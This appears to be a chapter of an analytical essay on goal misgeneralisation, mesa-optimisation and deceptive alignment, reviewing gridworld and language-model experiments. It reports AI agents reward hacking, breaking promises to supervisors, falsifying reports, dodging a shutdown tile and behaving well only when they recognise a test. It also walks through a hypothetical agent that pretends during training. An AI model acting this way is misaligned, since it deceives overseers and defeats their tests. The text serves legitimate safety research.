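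Such testing is possible only when there are few features. If objects had ten features, each present or absent, there would be 1,024 possible objects and about 524,000 pairs. With twenty features, there would be about 550 billion pairs.

### What small experiments leave out

In most of the maze and game experiments, the researchers who ran the probe had also planted the shortcut. For example, those who had put the cheese in the corner knew to move it. The results show that a probe works when the tester already suspects the right shortcut, but they don't show how often a tester without that knowledge would find it. Even in toy environments, researchers have missed shortcuts that nobody planted. The background textures that seem to have pushed some maze agents towards one colour channel went unnoticed until Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed them.

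Toy environments also contain few features that could become goals. When the only alternative to the cheese is the corner, the designer has more or less chosen the wrong goal in advance. This makes it risky to predict from them which wrong goal a larger system would learn. In Brown and Young's experiments, the features an agent already valued affected how much it valued new ones, so adding features could change which goal the agent learns as well as add candidates.

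The training method matters too. Agents trained with PPO lost their ability to pass the T-maze probe, while DQN agents with a large memory kept it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, compares a standard agent with one that used a method called ACE, both trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for an agent trained as a baseline. The ACE agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

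ACE had also continued to learn in the test levels, though without reward information there. These extra levels may explain the difference, and the test was not strictly a probe. Still, placing every rewarded coin at the end of a level evidently does not always produce an agent that runs past the coin. A result from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

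### Would a stronger learner simply find the cheese?

Small networks trained on easy tasks may also be more likely to learn reflexes than plans. This possibility came up in an online discussion of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. A commenter predicted that DreamerV3, a stronger learner, would reach the cheese more than 69% of the time, the rate then reported for the network. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3 as a general algorithm that learns a model of its environment and performs well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

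One of the researchers who had studied the network replied that a score above 90% in the test mazes would be somewhat surprising and a score above 99% very surprising. The commenter then offered even odds on a score above 90% and put the chance of a score above 99% at about 20%. The researcher also doubted that the original network was too weak, because a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer still learned to get the cheese in nearly every training episode. Even an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region sometimes went to the top-right corner.

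The commenter also suspected that the result depended on the training task, and expected an almost pure cheese-seeker if the cheese had appeared in both the top-right and bottom-right corners during training. The researcher thought that an agent trained this way might instead learn to go right.

Faster learning alone is no reason to expect a different goal. In the original training mazes, a mouse that first heads for the top-right region and then looks for the cheese gets nearly as much reward as one that seeks the cheese from the start, whichever algorithm trains it. A better argument for the commenter's prediction is that DreamerV3 learns to predict reward. The cheese moved within its 5 × 5 region, so a prediction based only on the corner would often have been wrong. But while DreamerV3 plays, a separate policy network chooses each move from the world model's internal state without searching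 through possible routes, and that network could still learn a shortcut.

No published experiment appears to have settled the dispute. It would be fairly easy to train several DreamerV3 agents on the same mazes and test them only on mazes where the cheese and the corner require different routes. If the agents reached the cheese in more than 90% of these tests, that would show that the maze network's mixed behaviour depended on its training method. It would not show that strong learners avoid shortcuts in general, because if the cheese were always on one square, DreamerV3's reward predictions would also fit both the cheese and the corner.

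### A language model in a gridworld

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in a gridworld written as text. They told the model to reach the goal and let it choose one move at a time. They did not train it on the task, so they had no training mazes whose regularities they could list and then break. Any shortcut had to come from the model's earlier training, which they did not control.

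The researchers compared each move with those of A\*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. It was always right on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes without loops. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. The correct moves change along with the grid, so a model that favoured one corner should have done worse in some versions. These tests can't detect a shortcut that still works after all of these changes, such as following the letter that marks the goal.

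The next tests added a key. In one grid, the key opened a door that blocked the way to the goal. Another grid had a key but no door. A third had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers compared it with a grid that was identical except that it had no key.

| Grid | Reaches the goal | Optimal moves | Picks up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
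| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Same two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

Most of the drop in success from about 99% to 71% comes from the layout rather than the useless key, because the model reached the goal only 75.5% of the time in the two-route grid without a key. The remaining difference of about four points could easily be chance, since there were only 100 pairs of runs.

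The model's moves are evidence that the key attracts it. In the grid with no door, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When there were two routes, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had chosen between them evenly. But the model could prefer one route for reasons unrelated to the key, so a fairer baseline is how often it took that route when the key was absent.

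Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key was worth having. The keys-and-chests agent that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved similarly, but researchers could retrain that agent with a different ratio of keys to chests and see what changed. They can change GPT-OSS-20B's prompt or the symbol for the key, but they can't easily retrain the model without its knowledge of games.

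To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained decoders to predict the contents of each grid square from the model's activations. A small neural network was right for about 70% to 75% of squares, while a linear decoder did much worse. The neural network found the goal square in at least 83% of cases for every grid size, but it also labelled many neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal.

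The decoded map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, as we might expect if the model chose good moves using a slightly inaccurate map. However, a blurred map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, so maps shifted at random by the same distance would be a useful comparison. Across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid, so the decoded map predicted the model's choices less well. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations, the maps accounted for more moves, though this is partly inevitable because more moves count as correct.

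Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations before and after the model reasoned in writing. Its accuracy on the next move was 66.5% with the later activations and 41.5% with the earlier ones. But the earlier activations were better for predicting five or more moves, which suggests that the model goes from a rough plan to choosing the next step. The decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because paths often continue in the same direction.

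The model may also not use the decoded map to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions used for decoding, did not change the choices. The evidence for a map here is therefore weaker than the evidence for plans in the Sokoban network.

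### Language models return to the AI Safety Gridworlds

In 2017, Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that includes the one with lava. Çağatan and Zhao converted them to text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026). Some of the environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps.

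Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models from 2025 without further training. The prompt described the grid and the possible moves but not the task. In one world, a tile may shut the agent down on its way to the goal, and the hidden reward is high if the agent doesn't avoid being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model accepted shutdown.

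Written reasoning can also help identify a capability failure. In the lava world, GPT-5-mini averaged −34 when about 40 was possible. In one run, it was below a lava tile but wrote that it was lined up with the safe gap, and then moved up. It was trying to avoid the lava but had misread the grid.

Another world has a supervisor who is sometimes absent. A short route crosses a tile that always lowers hidden reward but lowers observed reward only when the supervisor is present. All four models scored higher on observed reward than on hidden reward. They took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, so the gap does not show that they behaved differently when unsupervised. A model that could not detect the supervisor would have produced the same gap.

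The models' failures in Boat Race may partly reflect uncertainty about the task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on hidden reward with the ordinary prompt and 22 when told to complete laps. The Thinking version scored 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem, but adding the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on observed reward. In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the easy reward at once and never tried a full lap. In the supervisor world, encouraging exploration in the prompt or giving the models a longer record of their moves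 didn't prevent the failure. The largest model had a smaller gap between observed and hidden reward in that world, but its run ended before training finished.

A model that steps back and forth over an arrow is doing what its training rewarded, so its behaviour is a consequence of a badly chosen reward, not goal misgeneralisation. The island world is more relevant because its reward was correct. The agent must cross an island without stepping into the water, yet the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and let them avoid the penalty for further moves. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, but models that had learned to end a losing episode quickly would behave the same way.

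### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

An experimenter can't use outcome devaluation on a trained mouse agent, but language models can learn about rewards from text, which makes a similar test possible. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed models' beliefs about what their grader rewards. A grader is an automated process that scores answers during training. The researchers wanted to distinguish a model that does what its developer intends from one that does what it believes the grader rewards. The two act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

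Researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so that the copies would have no behaviour to imitate.

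Both copies then did the same coding tasks. Take one style feature, and let *p* be how often it appears in the work of the copy that learned that the grader prefers it. Let *q* be how often it appears in the work of the other copy, which learned that the grader prefers the opposite. Højmark and colleagues measure the difference between the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

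A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

The test includes a second party because an earlier version without one failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model could also follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes that explanation. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

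The method was applied to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

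| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise differed by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a task where the model could falsify a report.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of the four tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, whose training had led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average difference favouring the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for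 a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned to seek reward more strongly than the Kimi model.

This test isn't a probe as defined here because it requires further training, and its conclusions apply to the original model only if the documents changed little besides the intended beliefs. A small gap would also be hard to interpret. It might only mean that the model hadn't adopted those beliefs, since the team had to adjust its documents and training extensively to get reliable results. Even a large gap doesn't show whether the grader's approval is the model's final goal or a means to another one.

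### When one context tells little about another

Probes are useful partly because an agent's behaviour in one situation is usually evidence about its behaviour in others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models for which this assumption fails. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. After training on 1,500 examples, the model took each role about half the time.

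The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The model still answered the same questions when they carried the label used in training, so it had not lost the ability to answer them.

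A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the policy is a mixture $\sum_i w_i\pi_i$ of fixed roles, and $r_i$ is the average reward of role *i* in training. If training adjusts a score $\eta_i$ for each role, and the weights $w_i$ are proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, then following the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\Big(r_i-\sum_j w_j r_j\Big)$$

A role's score rises when its reward is above the current average and falls when it is below. Only the training questions affect $r_i$, so Alice loses nothing by refusing questions labelled B.

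In another experiment, the labels were years. The model mostly refused questions labelled with years after 2024. It learned to answer questions labelled 2025 after training on them, and then did the same for 2026, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept testing and retraining such a model on current tasks would keep seeing improvement, but the model would still fail on the next year's tasks.

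Barzdukas and colleagues planted both the roles and the labels, and they present the results as existence proofs. The effect also occurred in larger models and when two different kinds of questions replaced the labels. The researchers had difficulty making the set-up more realistic in several ways at once.

### Existence proofs, methods and rates

One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, however small the system it comes from. The corner-seeking mouse refutes the claim that a competent agent trained with a correct reward must have learned the intended goal. The Alice and Bob model refutes the claim that better performance on the training questions can't make a model worse at the same questions under another label. But neither example shows that any particular larger model has the same fault.

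Behavioural tests transfer more easily than methods for examining a network's internals, which depend more on the system. Comparing an agent with one that succeeds by accident makes sense in any environment, and it would have helped with the two-route grid. The paired robot tests and the reversed documents both check whether behaviour changes when the relevant fact changes. Small internal edits redirected the Sokoban agent, but similar edits to single layers of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect.

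The rates do not carry over from one setting to another. Even among the three gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent a proxy goal varied from about 1% to 10% under ordinary training. The 87% rate of broken promises comes from one o3 checkpoint, trained on one set of documents and tested on one task. A developer who wants to know how often a model fails has to measure it on that model, under conditions close to actual use.

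## What do probe results say about mesa-optimisation?

A mouse that runs to an empty corner is harmless, but it interests safety researchers partly because of an argument that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 about more advanced systems. They argued that training may produce a mesa-optimiser, that its objective may differ from the reward, and that such a system might have a reason to hide the difference.

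### Why training might produce a search

Training is itself a search, through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues ask when it would pay for training to produce a network that also searches. They measure the work in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Suppose training can do *P* bits of work in total, and the environment contains *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. Training spends *f*(*x*) bits on building a network that can do *x* bits of searching whenever it runs, and divides the rest among the *N* situations. Each situation then benefits from

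$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits of work, and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest.

As an invented example, suppose *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 2 situations, the best *x* is 1, and searching raises the total only from 50 bits to 50.5. With 20 situations, the best *x* is 10, and the total doubles from 5 bits to 10. In this toy model, prepared answers work well when there are few situations, but working out an answer on the spot becomes more useful as the environment gets more varied. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

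Searching can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. The list of turns through one long maze may take more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce the general method even from a single maze. Memory also helps, because it lets the network carry a half-finished search from one step to the next. But training changes the weights a little at a time, so it may never produce a search procedure if a partly built one is useless. Some tasks don't need search, such as tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play.

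### How the objective could go wrong

Training selects a mesa-optimiser by its behaviour, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour score equally well. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, an agent is rewarded for light from a lamp. Pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose objective is light and one whose objective is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can.

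A proxy may even have an advantage, because it saves computation. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but one who dislikes pain doesn't need to.

Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant, so a probe that included a potted plant would expose its goal. Another robot's goal is for as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. This robot is harder to detect, because it could pass every probe that didn't correct that belief and stop cleaning once it learned that the dirt still exists.

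### Three claims in one

Calling the corner-seeking mouse a misaligned mesa-optimiser means claiming that it searches internally, that it ranks options by an objective it represents, and that this objective differs from the intended goal. A failed probe supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The probe results give the most support to the claim about a different objective, though the support is indirect. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for whatever a system appears, from the outside, to be optimising. Even a brick has a trivial one. When a capable mouse runs past the cheese to the corner, its behavioural objective is evidently not the intended goal. The mouse has a mesa-objective only if it is a mesa-optimiser. In that case its mesa-objective probably differs from the intended goal too, although a mouse that searches for cheese and can't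 recognise it in a new place would fail in the same way.

We can't tell from the failure whether the mouse searches, because a mouse that follows stored directions and one that compares routes can both end up in the same empty corner. The mouse's ability to find its way through an unfamiliar maze is some evidence of search, but that evidence would be the same if the mouse had reached the cheese.

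| Evidence | Searches internally | Represents an objective | Objective differs from the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets lost in a probe | None | None | None |
| Finds its way to the wrong place | Weak | Weak | Strong, if it has an objective |
| Edits to an internal plan change its route | Strong | Some | None |

Langosco and colleagues point out that mesa-optimisation can also occur without goal misgeneralisation, since a mesa-optimiser may have the right objective. It could still cause trouble through the means it chooses. For example, a system with the objective of predicting accurately might make self-fulfilling prophecies, and it would pass a test that recorded only whether its predictions came true.

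### Does it matter whether the agent searches?

Langosco and colleagues state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation. In a later online discussion, one reader cited the paper as a demonstration of it, and another replied by pointing to the paper's disclaimer. A commenter who believed he had written the disclaimer then said he now saw the question as a matter of definition. He thought it reasonable to call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimiser, even if it does not search explicitly.

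Commenters raised a related objection when the keys-and-chests maze was still a proposal. One asked why internal search should matter, since the danger requires only that an agent's abilities carry over to new situations while its goal does not. Another largely agreed. He thought the maze would be a good demonstration of a learned goal going wrong, but noted that it would not automatically be an example of a mesa-optimiser.

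The objection is correct that, in any one situation, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is equally harmful whether it searches or follows a clever rule. But the difference matters when we predict what the agent will do in untested situations. A stored rule works only where it happens to apply, while a search can find ways to reach a goal that never came up in training or in any probe. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to have a coherent objective.

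The definition also affects what researchers look for inside a network. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Filan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who helped study the Sokoban network, described his original plan for detecting *scheming*. An AI schemes when it hides what it is doing, or why, from its developers or users. He expected such a system to predict the outcomes of several plans, score each outcome and carry out the plan with the highest score. Researchers might recognise the step that picks the highest score, even if they understood little else in the network.

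Garriga-Alonso had since come to doubt this. He suggested that an AI might only need to realise that it can't get what it wants unless it seems well-behaved, and then do whatever seems well-behaved at the moment. Filan replied that playing along during training might be that simple, but that getting around human safeguards afterwards could take a lot of planning. Garriga-Alonso agreed. A search for planning machinery might therefore miss an agent that is still playing along, even if it could find one that is carrying out a complicated scheme.

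### A planner without a clearly wrong goal

The Sokoban network is the best candidate for a learned mesa-optimiser in a toy environment, because it works out routes in its activations before it follows them. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "model organism", a small system that researchers study to understand larger ones. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. They aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimiser and what its true goal is.

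The evidence for planning is strong. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and also influences them. They noticed that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Garriga-Alonso told Filan that when the researchers let the network process the same image several times without moving, the circling in the next few steps disappeared. The agent apparently circles to give itself time to compute.

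The evidence about the network's objective is weaker. In training, the network gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for solving the level, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations that encode its plan to a value function, which measures how good each move is. These activations do not reflect the step penalty, so the researchers say the learned value function differs from the reward, "albeit in benign ways".

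The missing step penalty is weak grounds for saying that the network has a different objective. The network still favours shorter routes because of the way it searches, and whether that preference belongs to the search or the objective depends partly on how we describe the network, as it did for the mouse that might hate cheese. The penalty is also small, since taking ten extra steps lowers the reward by only 1 point, while solving a level with four boxes earns 14 points before the penalty. And if the designers mainly wanted an agent that solves levels, leaving out the penalty does not make its objective differ from the intended goal.

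The network also estimates how much reward is still to come, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the squares on its planned routes. If so, the network has information about route length but does not directly use it to choose a route.

The experiments therefore do not show that any one agent is a misaligned mesa-optimiser, which would both search and pursue the wrong goal. They show competent pursuit of the wrong goal only in the maze and CoinRun agents, and search only in the Sokoban network.

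Garriga-Alonso thinks that simple mazes select only weakly for long-term planning, because a mouse can head up and right and correct its mistakes on the way. He and his colleagues had also trained a different kind of network on mazes and found that it solved them by blocking off dead ends, a method that doesn't carry over to other problems. Researchers can easily train a maze agent to pursue a wrong goal, but the agent can also succeed with very little planning.

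A researcher could try to get both kinds of evidence from one agent. Suppose every Sokoban target in training lay on a red patch of floor, and in the probe, the researcher separated the targets from the patches. If the agent pushed boxes onto red patches without targets, it would have failed the probe competently. The researcher could then check whether the planned routes inside the network also started from the red patches, and whether editing those routes changed the agent's moves. If both were true, the experiment would support all three claims about the same agent.

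### An agent that knows when it is in training

So far we have assumed that an agent behaves in a probe as it would in ordinary use. This assumption fails for what Hubinger and colleagues call a *deceptively aligned* mesa-optimiser, which does what the reward favours only to protect a different objective of its own.

Their example is an agent on a 3 × 3 grid that starts in the bottom-left corner. The reward is for reaching the top-left corner, A, but the agent wants to reach the top-right corner, B, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first and second. If the agent goes to B in either of those, training replaces its objective with the reward and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three episodes.

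Hubinger and colleagues think that three conditions are necessary for this behaviour. First, the agent must care about what happens after training next changes its weights. An agent that cared only about the current episode, for instance, would go straight to B. Second, the agent must have some idea of what training selects for. Third, it must expect the threat of being changed to end eventually. The agent in the example is hypothetical, and Hubinger and colleagues stipulate that it knows all the relevant facts.

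A probe does not change the agent's weights, but the agent may still have a reason to pass. If developers retrain or discard agents that fail, an agent that knows this has the same incentive to perform well in a probe as in training. The maze agents can't reason this way, because the images they see contain no information about their training.

### A theorem about tests and what they leave open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats the problem as one of statistical inference. Let θ be a hypothesis about what the agent is really aiming at, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$ the probability that such an agent takes action *a*. Here *h* is the history of the interaction so far, and *z* is any signal that helps to distinguish a test from ordinary use. The theorem makes three assumptions:

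- The tester observes the agent only in a finite set of histories.
- Some of the possible policies can respond to *z*.
- There are two hypotheses whose policies agree on every history in the test and differ on some history outside it.

It follows that the tester can't tell those two hypotheses apart from behaviour. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a test history under hypothesis θ. If the signal can take only a few values, this amounts to

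$$P_\theta(\text{history})=\sum_{z}s(z)\,\prod_{i}q_i\;\pi_\theta(a_i\mid h_i,z)$$

Here *s*(*z*) is the probability of the signal *z* during the test, and $q_i$ is the probability that the tester gives the agent its observation at step *i*. The agent then takes action $a_i$ based on the history $h_i$. The two hypotheses differ only in π, and by assumption their policies agree throughout the test. Every history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does any score the tester calculates from the histories.

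The third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion, and the proof never uses the second. An agent that seeks green tiles and one that seeks starred tiles satisfy the theorem without recognising anything as a test. The signal *z* matters because it makes the third assumption easier to believe. If an agent can detect tests, its policy could behave well in any number of ordinary-looking test situations and differently when the signal is absent. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional. The theorem does not imply that testing is useless or that a well-behaved agent is deceiving anyone.

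A second result is more informative, because it limits how far behaviour can differ. Let *R* record whether the agent is in a test or in ordinary use, each with probability one half, and let *I*(*Z*; *R*) be the information about *R* in everything the agent observes. Then

$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

where *V* is the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any kind of action in tests and in use. Suppose the only clue is a signal that points to the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It carries about 0.02 units of information (measured with natural logarithms), so *V* is at most 0.2. If such an agent does something harmful in 1% of tests, it could do so in up to about 21% of ordinary use.

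A probe must differ from training to break a shortcut, but any difference from ordinary use can help an agent recognise that it is being tested.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a 10 × 10 grid on which an agent crosses a bridge over lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, while in ordinary use they are there only half the time. One policy always avoids the lava. Another takes a safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 simulated episodes of each kind, they failed as follows:

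| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro specified both policies by hand, so the numbers are evidence of what such a policy would do, not of whether training would produce one. A tester who suspected that the guardrails affected behaviour could also remove them, as in any other shortcut-breaking test. But a failure without guardrails would not show that the agent had been behaving well only for the test, because the example's third policy would also fail. It needs the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them.

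### A "treacherous" agent in a gridworld

A demonstration on an online forum tried to make deceptive alignment more concrete, because its author thought sceptical researchers would find a working example easier to discuss than a theoretical claim. The agent starts at (0, 0) and should climb as high as it can while staying close to the diagonal. Training covers only heights up to 5, and from height 6 upwards the agent counts as being beyond human control. One agent, which looked a single step ahead, stayed near the diagonal and ended at (10, 10). A second agent followed the diagonal closely up to the height where it expected human control to end, then left the diagonal.

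The author had built in much of this behaviour, including the second agent's simulation of its future moves, whereas a mesa-optimiser's search has to come from training. The second agent did learn its own estimate of what training penalised, and this estimate was badly wrong in places where the agent had not trained. One reader complained that the description left unclear which other parts were learned and which were hard-coded.

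The author later found a programming error that had let the agent lower its predicted penalty by changing the estimate itself, then corrected it and ran the training 20 times. Two agents behaved treacherously, though less so than the original. Another seven clearly went astray or did not climb far, and the remaining eleven mostly or fully did what the designer wanted.

An agent that leaves the diagonal above height 5 is not necessarily treacherous, because any agent may go wrong where it has had no training. The original agent's estimate gave it a reason to go up and to the left everywhere, yet it kept to the diagonal at low heights, as a pretending agent would. But it still did not go left after passing height 6, when it no longer had a reason to pretend. A better test would change only the height at which the agent expects human control to end. If the agent then left the diagonal at the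 new height, it would be hard to explain its earlier good behaviour without that expectation.

### How much recognition does it take to spoil a pass?

On the 7 × 7 grid, with the goal moved to the bottom-right corner, a pass favoured the planner over the corner-seeker by 924 to 1. Suppose the corner-seeker recognises a probe with probability *q* and goes to the goal whenever it does. It then passes with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/924, so a pass favours the planner by at most 1/*q* to 1. The ratio falls to about 90 if the corner-seeker recognises one probe in a hundred, and to about 2 if it recognises half of them.

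More probes help only if the agent's chances of recognising them are independent. If *q* is one half, ten independent passes favour the planner by about 1,000 to 1. But if there is a 50% chance that the agent has learned a feature that lets it recognise all ten, the ratio stays at about 2 to 1.

A pass is therefore most trustworthy when the agent is too simple to recognise a test, as the mice are. It is less trustworthy when the agent understands its situation well enough to meet the conditions for deceptive alignment, and those are the agents that prompted the concern. A competent failure is still evidence that such an agent is pursuing a goal other than the intended one, because an agent that recognises a probe and wants to pass has no reason to fail on purpose.

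Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from a network's activations, because two agents that behave identically in a test may compute their actions differently. This would help only if researchers could tell which computation corresponds to which aim. They can read much of the Sokoban network's plan directly, but that network has only about 1.3 million parameters, about 1% as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
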